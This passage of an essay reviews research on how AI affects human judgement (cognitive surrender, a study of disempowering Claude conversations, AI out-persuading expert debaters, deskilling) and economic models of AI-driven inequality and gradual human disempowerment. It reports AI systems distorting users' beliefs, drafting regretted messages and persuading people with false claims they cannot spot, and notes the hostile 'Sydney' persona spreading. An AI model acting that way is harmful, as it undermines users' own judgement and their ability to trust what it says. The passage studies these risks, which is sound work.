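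In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, their participants were right about 46 per cent of the time on their own, 71 per cent with an AI that gave the correct answer and roughly 31 per cent with an AI that gave a wrong one. On these figures, people using an AI that was right only 40 per cent of the time would do no worse on average than they would alone (0.4 × 71 + 0.6 × 31 = 47). People can therefore surrender their judgement and still get more answers right, so accuracy is a poor measure of subjectivity.

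Many participants did not surrender. In the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy thinking hard were better at resisting bad advice. This gives Chan's claim some support, but his claim was about most people, and not everyone enjoys thinking hard.

### What people ask Claude to decide

Quiz questions are very different from real-life decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

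They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which takes three forms:

- The AI could distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her.
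- The user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user hands over actions that express her values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. Rates were much higher for some subjects when Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those on health, had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use.

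Users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a lover or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to write that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to say so.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, in any of its three forms, received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Users therefore gave lower ratings when they noticed harm, but approved of some conversations that had harmed them without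 their noticing.

This could matter a great deal if companies train their models on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one of the scoring models that developers use in training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers. The share of rated conversations with the potential to disempower users rose during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

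The percentages are only approximate. Claude's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale that would count "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone asked for more help over time. Their definition of disempowerment mostly leaves out skill loss, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation doesn't count.

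The study therefore bears on whether people take the easier path of letting AI judge for them. Most people, most of the time, don't do this to any great extent. Those who do are concentrated in relationships, the area where Danaher's case looked weakest, because a couple introduced by an app still run their own marriage. But some of Claude's users were constantly asking it what to say to their partners.

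### Losing the argument

AI could also weaken people's judgement by overwhelming it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

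The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Some of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did. They matched it only when the researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Without these limits, the AI averaged 294 words a message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them.

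In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p.

Changing one's mind after hearing good reasons is an exercise of judgement, so being persuaded doesn't by itself show weak judgement. The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, so they weren't deferring to AI as such. More worryingly, they could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is relevant to the premise that institutions can't make up for weak judgement in individuals, because elections and juries depend on ordinary people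 weighing arguments. It also makes a second AI arguing the other side less likely to be enough to protect people, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and nobody knows whether daily conversations would have a more lasting effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they learned that it intended to persuade them, even though nearly all of its claims passed an accuracy check.

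### Practice with AI and performance without it

Unlike these experiments, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's abilities decline. The trial took place in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15 per cent of the course. Some classes practised with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

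*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary chatbot improved students' results in practice by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later test without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI, and students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had it. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learnt, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine.

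This study is the best evidence for the premise that people form judgement by exercising it, because the researchers randomly chose which classes got AI. It also shows that whether AI removes the need for that exercise depends on how people design the AI. But the students failed to acquire a new skill over a few lessons, rather than losing one they already had, and they may have caught up by the summer. Solving an equation is also a narrower ability than judging whether an elderly father should move into a care home.

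Testing the claim that people keep their judgement only by exercising it requires studying people who were already skilled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious tissue on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

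The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. If the two groups were alike, about 60 more patients in every thousand went home with an undetected adenoma. The medical education site HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large.

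This wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so the groups may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The clinics were doing many more colonoscopies by then, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may have got used to the system catching what they missed. This would be a change in willingness rather than skill, as in Marcoccia's experiments, and a doctor might reverse it within a week by deciding to look harder.

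Other research on colonoscopy with AI points the opposite way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". This is plausible, since a system that keeps pointing out growths a doctor has missed could teach her what to look for. The evidence that experts lose skills by using AI is therefore suggestive at best, and weaker than the evidence that students who use it can fail to gain them.

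### Go and chess

People have had superhuman machines in two fields for years. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, four games to one. If superior machines discouraged people from thinking, professional Go play should have got worse.

The quality of professional Go players' moves had been fairly steady for decades, and it rose after AlphaGo's victory. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. After AlphaGo's victory, players also began to make more moves that nobody had recorded in the same position before, and these new moves tended to be good.

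Shin and colleagues found that memorising the programs' moves couldn't fully explain the players' improvement and was unlikely to explain the novelty of their play, according to Scientific American. Some players seem to have learnt new ideas from the programs and then used them in positions the programs hadn't shown them. This is like working through the perfect adviser's explanation instead of just taking the advice.

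The study can't prove that AlphaGo caused the change, since there was no comparison group of Go players without AI. It also provides little evidence of how the players felt. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player now had an opponent nobody could defeat. His explanation is close to what Anders meant by Promethean shame, but thousands of other professionals and serious amateurs kept playing.

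In December 2022, twenty-five years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. Many of these accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* contributed a lot to the boom. But people plainly stayed interested in making their own moves even though a phone could make better ones. They play to enjoy thinking and to beat each other, and they can still do both when machines play better.

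This is strong evidence against the claim that human judgement must weaken wherever machines surpass it. It is weaker evidence about offices and hospitals, because Go and chess professionals work under unusual conditions. They can study with an excellent program, but they must compete without it, and they quickly learn whether they won. A chess player who consults a phone during a tournament game can expect to lose the game and perhaps his career. An insurance company, by contrast, has no reason to stop its staff from using the better tool, and a customer who gets the wrong policy may not discover it for twenty years.

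In Go and chess, institutions preserved human judgement by requiring it. This supports KunYuan's remedy, but it is also evidence against his pessimistic premise that institutions can't sustain such a capacity. However, people value human effort in these games for its own sake. This is less true of surgery, where few patients would choose a surgeon who refused help because operating unaided was more interesting.

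### From months to generations

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour for each participant, and the colonoscopy study covered about six months. The records from Go and chess are much longer, but they concern one activity at a time. The erosion argument is about people who have relied on AI since childhood in nearly every field, and whose teachers did the same. No such people exist yet, since the oldest children born after OpenAI released ChatGPT are about four.

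It isn't clear whether the present evidence understates or overstates how far human judgement would decline. If KunYuan is right that accurate advice is more dangerous than inaccurate advice, a superintelligence that was almost never wrong could weaken judgement much more than any experiment suggests. But it might also be a far better teacher than GPT-4 was in 2023, and societies would have decades to work out rules like those of tournament chess. We can't tell which of these effects would be larger by extending a trend from a few months of data.

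A study that directly tested whether AI weakens human judgement would have to follow children from about age eight to thirty. Researchers would randomly assign whole schools to different policies, because classmates share tools. Some schools would allow AI freely, some would allow it only after pupils had written down their own attempt, and some would ban it in particular subjects.

Every two years, the participants would tackle unfamiliar problems without AI. They would decide what the question was, weigh witnesses who contradicted each other, say when the evidence wasn't good enough, and defend their decision to someone who lost out because of it. Some problems should come from fields none of them had practised, to test whether judgement transfers. In a separate test with real stakes, they would use an AI that was wrong on some questions, without being warned about the errors. Their marks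 for ordinary work with AI would be a poor measure of their judgement, as the Turkish students' practice results show.

If the pupils with unrestricted AI did worse, the researchers could give a randomly chosen half of them a year of unaided practice. A full recovery would mean the damage was reversible, and KunYuan says he would then revise his theory. Including a group of adults who had learnt to judge before they had AI would help to distinguish losing judgement from never forming it. To test the fear of a break between generations, the researchers would need to repeat the whole study in schools whose teachers had grown up with AI, which would take about forty years.

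Such a study would probably understate the effect of AI, because children in the schools without it would use it at home. The assistants the children started with would also be obsolete long before they left school. A cheaper option, which a government could start now, is to give a sample of fifteen-year-olds the same test of judgement every year, taken without AI. The results couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, but they would provide a baseline for the children born since ChatGPT's release, who won't start turning fifteen until late 2037.

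## Social imbalance, and how superhuman machines could widen it

Machines could take first place from all humans at once, and a whole population could lose the habit of judging for itself. The third argument is about people growing apart from one another. Writers on AI have at least four gaps in mind:

- Income: what people receive in a year from wages, rent, dividends and benefits.
- Ownership: how much of the land, shares and machinery each of them holds.
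- Countries: how much richer the average person is in one country than in another.
- Enhancement: how much more some people can do because of technology in their brains or bodies.

Ownership is far more unequal than income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) puts the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Shares in public companies are even more concentrated, with the richest 1 per cent of households owning 54 per cent of them and the poorest half owning 1 per cent. Most people can get by despite this because they earn their living from work. But if AI moved income from workers to owners, the gap in income would come to resemble the much larger gap in ownership.

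### How capital can outgrow labour

Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use hammers to explain the usual relation between capital and labour. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less, and workers become scarcer relative to hammers and better paid. The gap between owners and workers therefore tends to correct itself, but it would stop doing so if capital no longer needed workers.

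A standard formula shows where the change happens:

Y = [aK^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Y is the economy's output, K is its capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is human labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets capital's weight in production. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machinery per worker, s is 2.

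Suppose that workers and owners are each paid what their last unit adds to output. Then the formula implies that

capital income ÷ labour income = (a ÷ (1−a)) × (K ÷ L)^((s−1)/s)

If s is above 1, the exponent is positive, so owners' income grows faster than workers' income as capital accumulates, and labour's share of the total falls. If s is below 1, the exponent is negative and labour's share rises. If s is exactly 1, the shares stay constant.

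In a hypothetical economy that illustrates the difference, a is 0.4, L is 1, and capital grows from 1 to 100. Throughout, the top tenth of the population owns 70 per cent of the capital and earns 10 per cent of the wages.

| | K = 1 | K = 100, s = 2 | K = 100, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 21.2 | 1.66 |
| Wage | 0.60 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 13% | 99% |
| Top tenth's share of income | 34% | 62% | 10% |

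When s is 0.5, the owners' hundredfold investment leaves them with less income than they started with, because they have far more tools than workers can use. When s is 2, their income keeps growing. Nobody in that economy becomes poorer, and the income of someone who owns nothing and lives on wages rises 4.6-fold, but the top tenth's income rises almost 39-fold.

### When wages fall

In this formula, more capital always raises wages as long as s is finite, because people still have something to add. Wages can fall when a machine does a person's whole job. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model this as "machine labour" that is a perfect substitute for human labour. Machine workers at first compete with people for the same factories and offices, which moves income from workers to the buildings' owners. In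 the invented economy, with s at 0.5 and capital at 1, adding enough machine workers to double the workforce raises output by 43 per cent and cuts the wage by about half.

This need not last. If investors then double the number of factories and offices too, the wage returns to its original level. But nobody can double the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if production requires land or some other fixed resource, that resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the resource's owners collect the gains.

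The price of a machine that can do a job limits what people can earn for doing it. If a bookkeeper charges £25 an hour and equally good software costs £40 for the same work, she keeps her clients. If the software's price falls to £5, nobody will pay her more than £5. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if this limit fell below the cost of living, people couldn't survive on the wage that would get them hired, so without state support they would be unemployed.

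The ceiling is less alarming in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that enough computing power can do any job and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as energy production, logistics and science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and design. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, though people may still help with it, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

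In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. People and machines used to make each other more productive, but now their contributions only add up. A person earns A times the computing power that her work saves. Since A settles at a constant, her pay stops rising with the economy. Labour's share of income, H ÷ (Q + H), shrinks towards zero as Q grows.

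Restrepo's figures suggest that this point is some way off. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those estimates, eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. The estimate for computers dates from early 2023, and companies have added a great deal of capacity since, but labour's share in his formula falls to a half only when the computers' total capacity equals that of human brains.

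Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up no lower than before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to keep them from moving there. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that the AI economy could also use. Horses had this problem when tractors arrived, since a farm without tractors still needed land to grow oats.

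Even if total wages rise, some workers' wages can fall sharply. A translator who loses contract work to machines may move to novels, but once machines can translate those too, she has no other translation work to move to. Restrepo expects a gradual adjustment if computing power is scarce, because firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing power. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms instead, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' wages.

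Korinek and Stiglitz also consider machines that own property and act for themselves. Such machines could multiply faster than people and outbid them for land and energy, until people could no longer afford enough children to replace themselves. The economists suggest giving people some resources they are forbidden to sell, a kind of "reservation" in an economy run by AI. They admit that their discussion of this future requires some suspension of disbelief.

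### Trammell and Patel's spiral

As labour's share of income falls, incomes become as unequal as ownership, and ownership can itself become more unequal. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that it tends to do so indefinitely, unless wars or spendthrift heirs intervene, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital still needed workers to operate it, but expect him to be right about a future in which machines can do everything.

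Trammell and Patel think that if AI automated everything, and everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates and earn different returns, and small differences compound. If one fortune grows at 6 per cent a year and another of the same size at 5 per cent, the first will be about 2.6 times as large as the second after a century.

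The best returns may also be out of most people's reach. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and ordinary savers can seldom buy shares in them. The poorer half of Americans keep about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel don't expect a modest house near Kansas City to gain much value from automation, because it isn't useful for building robots.

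New fortunes have often overtaken old ones because founders and early employees owned part of a fast-growing firm. Trammell and Patel expect this route to close once the entrepreneurs are machines, which belong to people who already have capital. Heirs who spent their inheritance could no longer earn it back, and parents who foresaw this would have good reason to tie up the money in trusts. After a few generations, people's place in society might depend almost entirely on how rich their ancestors were when automation arrived.

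The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines and know-how that made their underused workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, cheap labour gives investors no reason to build factories in poor countries. Differences in wealth between countries would then persist, roughly in line with the capital each started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa.

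### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

Trammell and Patel describe an end state in which almost all income goes to capital. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) calls this a knife-edge case. He accepts that AI may make labour easy to replace, but points out that labour's share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if it always earns enough to cover the machines' loss of value and to persuade savers to wait for their money.

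Fast progress makes this harder because it lowers the value of existing machines. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value in a year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price every year. Albrecht thinks investment may stop well short of infinity, with capital taking perhaps 70 or 80 per cent of income. But chips lose value quickly because better ones come out, and the better ones give the next investor more computing power for each pound, so part of his argument is also a reason to expect more investment.

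Who is right about the limit doesn't matter very much for social imbalance, because most of the widening happens early, in the range that Albrecht finds plausible. In the invented economy, a twentyfold increase in capital cuts labour's share of income from 60 per cent to about 25 and raises the top tenth's share from 34 per cent to 55. Cutting labour's share to 1 per cent would take about 22,000 times the original capital.

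### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel say that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They think such a tax would in some respects be easier to defend than today's taxes, because governments would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages.

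Collecting the tax would be harder, because an investor who dislikes a country's taxes can put new money elsewhere. Suppose someone has equal holdings in two countries and reinvests the profits from both in one of them. At a return of 5 per cent, that holding would take almost a decade to become twice the size of the other, compared with less than a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories could also be built almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

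Albrecht's objection would apply even if every country charged the same rate. Savers who want a certain return after tax will invest less until capital is scarce enough to provide it, and workers will have fewer machines to work with. The effect can be large. In the invented economy with s at 2 and capital at 100, each unit of capital earns 0.184. If savers insist on exactly that return after tax, a 10 per cent tax on capital income eventually shrinks the capital stock from 100 to 29 and cuts the wage by 40 per cent. Giving all the revenue to wage-earners makes up only about half of their loss.

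This result depends on savers refusing any lower return, which is Albrecht's benchmark but an extreme assumption. Many of the very rich save because they have more money than they can spend, and a lower return wouldn't necessarily make them spend it. Existing machines also stay in place until they wear out. Trammell and Patel concede that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does today, but they think it is still worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances. Around half of what people leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so an inheritance tax should discourage less saving.

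Governments could also tax consumption or a fixed resource such as land, a suggestion by the economist Basil Halperin that Albrecht mentions. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing land because a tax can't reduce the amount of it. If landowners collected the gains from AI, as in their model, the state could compensate everyone who lost out without discouraging production. But Trammell and Patel argue that natural resources currently earn too little to pay for much redistribution. Both views could be right at different times, since land would earn more as it became the constraint on growth.

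Korinek and Stiglitz also answer the objection that redistribution interferes with the market, arguing that taxes and benefits would only do what a perfect market would have done. If everyone could have bought insurance against AI before knowing whether they would be a worker or an inventor, most people would have wanted it, and the winners would now be paying the losers under contract. No such insurance existed, partly because nobody can write a contract about something that hasn't been invented yet.

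### Falling prices and human company

In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could supply everybody with everything. Food has become so cheap that nobody judges their spending by what it cost in 1700, and other goods could become similarly cheap. He also finds it odd to imagine machines so capable still obeying the property laws of 2025.

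The first point is right about goods that machines can make more of. In the invented economy, even the person who owns nothing can buy 4.6 times as much as before. But average income has risen 21-fold, and the supply of land in the city centre is fixed. If the price of a home there rises in line with average income, she can afford less than a quarter as much of it as before. She may have a much better kitchen but have to travel two hours to see her friends. Somebody also has to pay for what the robots make, even if they could supply everybody.

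Ben Thompson also argues that people will keep finding new work. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1 per cent did. Nobody in 1810 could have predicted the jobs that replaced farming, such as podcasting. He expects many future jobs to exist because people want other people, and will prefer a lover, an artist or a voice on the radio to be human.

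Restrepo doubts that the human touch is priceless. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better artificial doctor because it lacked empathy. They probably wouldn't, but they want the best treatment for their child, whereas a fan who wants to hear a particular singer wants something that more computing power couldn't supply. The cost of a machine doesn't limit wages in jobs like the singer's.

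Whether work that customers prefer humans to do would keep up labour's share of income depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel define it, requires only a machine-made alternative good enough to stop people moving most of their spending to the human version, even if people still do some jobs. If a family that is twenty times richer spends twenty times as much on live music, tutors and handmade furniture, the people who provide these things will share in the growth. If it spends only three times as much, those providers will fall behind. A preference for humans may not support many incomes. Millions of people still prefer human chess players to programs, but very few players make a living from the game.

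### What the figures show so far

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that past data do not support their mechanism. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates of s from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour in the American economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. It has recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, but capital's share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Albrecht takes the estimates as a reason for caution. They are a good reason to doubt that the spiral has begun, but we can't infer from them what s will be once machines do work that no machine could do in the period studied.

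The signs of trouble are clearer for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in those jobs held steady or grew. This looks more like the uneven transition Restrepo describes than a general collapse in the demand for labour. The gap doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, but firms may be using AI for the simple tasks they used to give to beginners. If so, the decline could spread to more experienced workers as AI improves, or the gap could close as young people train for other work.

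If AI makes companies more valuable, who gains will depend on who owns them. On Trammell and Patel's figures, if the value of American households' shares rose by $100 billion and everyone's holdings grew in proportion, $54 billion would go to the richest 1 per cent and $1 billion to the poorest half. About 42 per cent of Americans had no shares in 2022. A rise in share prices would therefore widen the gap in share wealth even if nobody lost a job.

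### Would enhancement divide people into classes?

Agapova and colleagues expect people with upgraded minds and bodies to form the top layer of society, and a reader of Vinge's 1993 draft had the same worry. Korinek and Stiglitz make an economic argument, starting from the observation that natural human intelligence varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next-cleverest species. If people could buy intelligence, the richest might become many times more productive than everyone else. They would have to keep buying more, since other rich people could overtake them. Everyone else would make do with technology old enough to be free, and would fall further behind the faster technology improved. Korinek and Stiglitz call the two classes "the gods" and "the useless", names they borrow from Yuval Noah Harari.

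No existing brain interface comes close to creating a class divide. The implants that companies have tested in people are mainly meant to restore lost abilities, for example by letting a paralysed man move a cursor with his thoughts, which a healthy person can already do by hand. To create a class divide, an implant would have to give healthy people something they couldn't get from the same AI system on a phone, and it isn't obvious what that would be. A faster connection would help only if connection speed were the limit, but most people can ask a question in a few seconds and then need much longer to understand the answer.

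High prices alone wouldn't produce separate classes either. Mobile phones were once luxuries for the rich, and billions of people now have one. Korinek and Stiglitz make a less comforting comparison with healthcare. Some countries treat it as a right, others leave more of it to people's ability to pay, and life expectancy in the richest countries is two-thirds higher than in the poorest. Access to enhancement could vary in the same way. Surgery may also stay expensive for longer than electronics because it requires skilled staff and follow-up care, unless machines take over that work.

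Even if human enhancement works, it might matter less than owning computing power. Suppose an implant allowed a lawyer to do the work of fifty. In Restrepo's model, she would earn fifty times the ordinary wage, but no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. As the economy's computing power grew, her wage would become a smaller share of total income, as would everyone else's. The elite would be the people who owned the data centres, whether or not they had implants. Enhancement would create a lasting economic elite only if humans combined with machines remained much better than machines alone.

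Longer life could divide people more than higher intelligence would. Large fortunes tend to break up when their owners die, because heirs split them, give them away or waste them. Trammell and Patel mention in passing a world in which ancestors never die. Someone who lived for 300 years and kept reinvesting could come to own most of a town without being any cleverer than his neighbours.

If any of this happened, the divide would be biological in that people's bodies would differ, but children would inherit the money to buy an implant rather than the implant itself. A government could therefore close the gap by paying for everyone's implants, which would be harder to do if the difference were genetic. And if Buchanan is right that everyone above the threshold for being a person has the same moral status, enhancement wouldn't give people a higher one.

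### When inequality becomes a civilisational risk

Inequality becomes a civilisational risk when the people who lose from it can no longer undo it, or when it changes what they think their purpose is. Otherwise, an unequal society can be unjust without risking lasting damage. If the top tenth's share of income rose to 62 per cent and voters then halved it, for example, they would have corrected an injustice.

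Societies have sometimes undone very unequal ownership. After 1945 Japan's government bought out most of the country's landlords and sold the land cheaply to the tenants who farmed it. But it did so under American occupation. If the whole world had the same few owners, there would be no outside power to force a reform on them.

Trammell and Patel describe how even the owners of capital might lose control of it. People already set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the family money, and AI systems could carry out such instructions much more reliably than human trustees. American foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but if returns were 30 per cent, a foundation that did so would still grow by almost a quarter a year. Eventually, AI systems could be managing most of the world's capital according to the wishes of people who had been dead for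 centuries. This would damage humanity's ability to govern itself even if those people had been generous.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, argues in a 2026 column for Mint that a basic income wouldn't be enough, because a tiny elite that controlled AI could push society past the point at which democracy breaks down. He proposes a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group can hold. In another Mint column, he calls for a tax on the very rich to fund transfers to people on low incomes. It is unclear whether governments would still listen to citizens whose work they didn't need. But Basu is right to distinguish a basic income from a cap on wealth, because everyone could have enough to live on while the gap in ownership kept growing.

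The change in how people see themselves is harder to measure. Restrepo points out that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Work has given people both money and the knowledge that others depend on them. Korinek and Stiglitz note that most people find a meaningful life after they retire, which suggests that they can manage without a job. But retirees have decades of useful work to look back on, unlike a 20-year-old who had never been needed. If this difference turned out to matter, Korinek and Stiglitz think it could be better to subsidise jobs than to pay people the same amount not to work. The subsidy would keep people at work, although they might know that a machine could do their jobs more cheaply.

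## How the three losses could reinforce one another

Work has also given people power, because those who run firms and governments couldn't do without them. A government that relies on its people for taxes and soldiers has reason to keep them productive and reasonably loyal, and a firm has to offer something to its workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI would end that dependence. The result would be a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without any machine seizing power or disobeying its owners.

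### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also influence them without trying, because institutions depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence is larger, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the American economy, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent. People therefore do most of the work and choose most of what firms make. If AI does the work, less money reaches households, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Competition pushes firms to switch to AI, and so do rules that require employers to pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers but not for AI. Firms and students may also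 stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

Songs, beliefs and customs compete to spread, and until now only people could spread them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. This limit disappears once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small and mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way.

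The argument about the state follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to rulers' need for their subjects' money and service. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. AI systems could reduce that need by bringing in revenue, doing paperwork and policing the streets. Rulers know that human police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI system that worked as its owners intended would never refuse.

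Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people might still live well, growing richer but having less influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

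However, institutions have often treated people terribly while depending on them. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour, and Atlantic slavery lasted for more than three centuries. Being useful protects people mainly when they can refuse to cooperate, which slaves could do only at great risk. Conversely, retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge both the atrocities and the importance of votes, and claim only that institutions couldn't ignore people's basic needs for ever without collapsing. Their argument is most convincing where people are free to withhold something valuable, because AI would make that refusal harmless to institutions.

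### Round the loop

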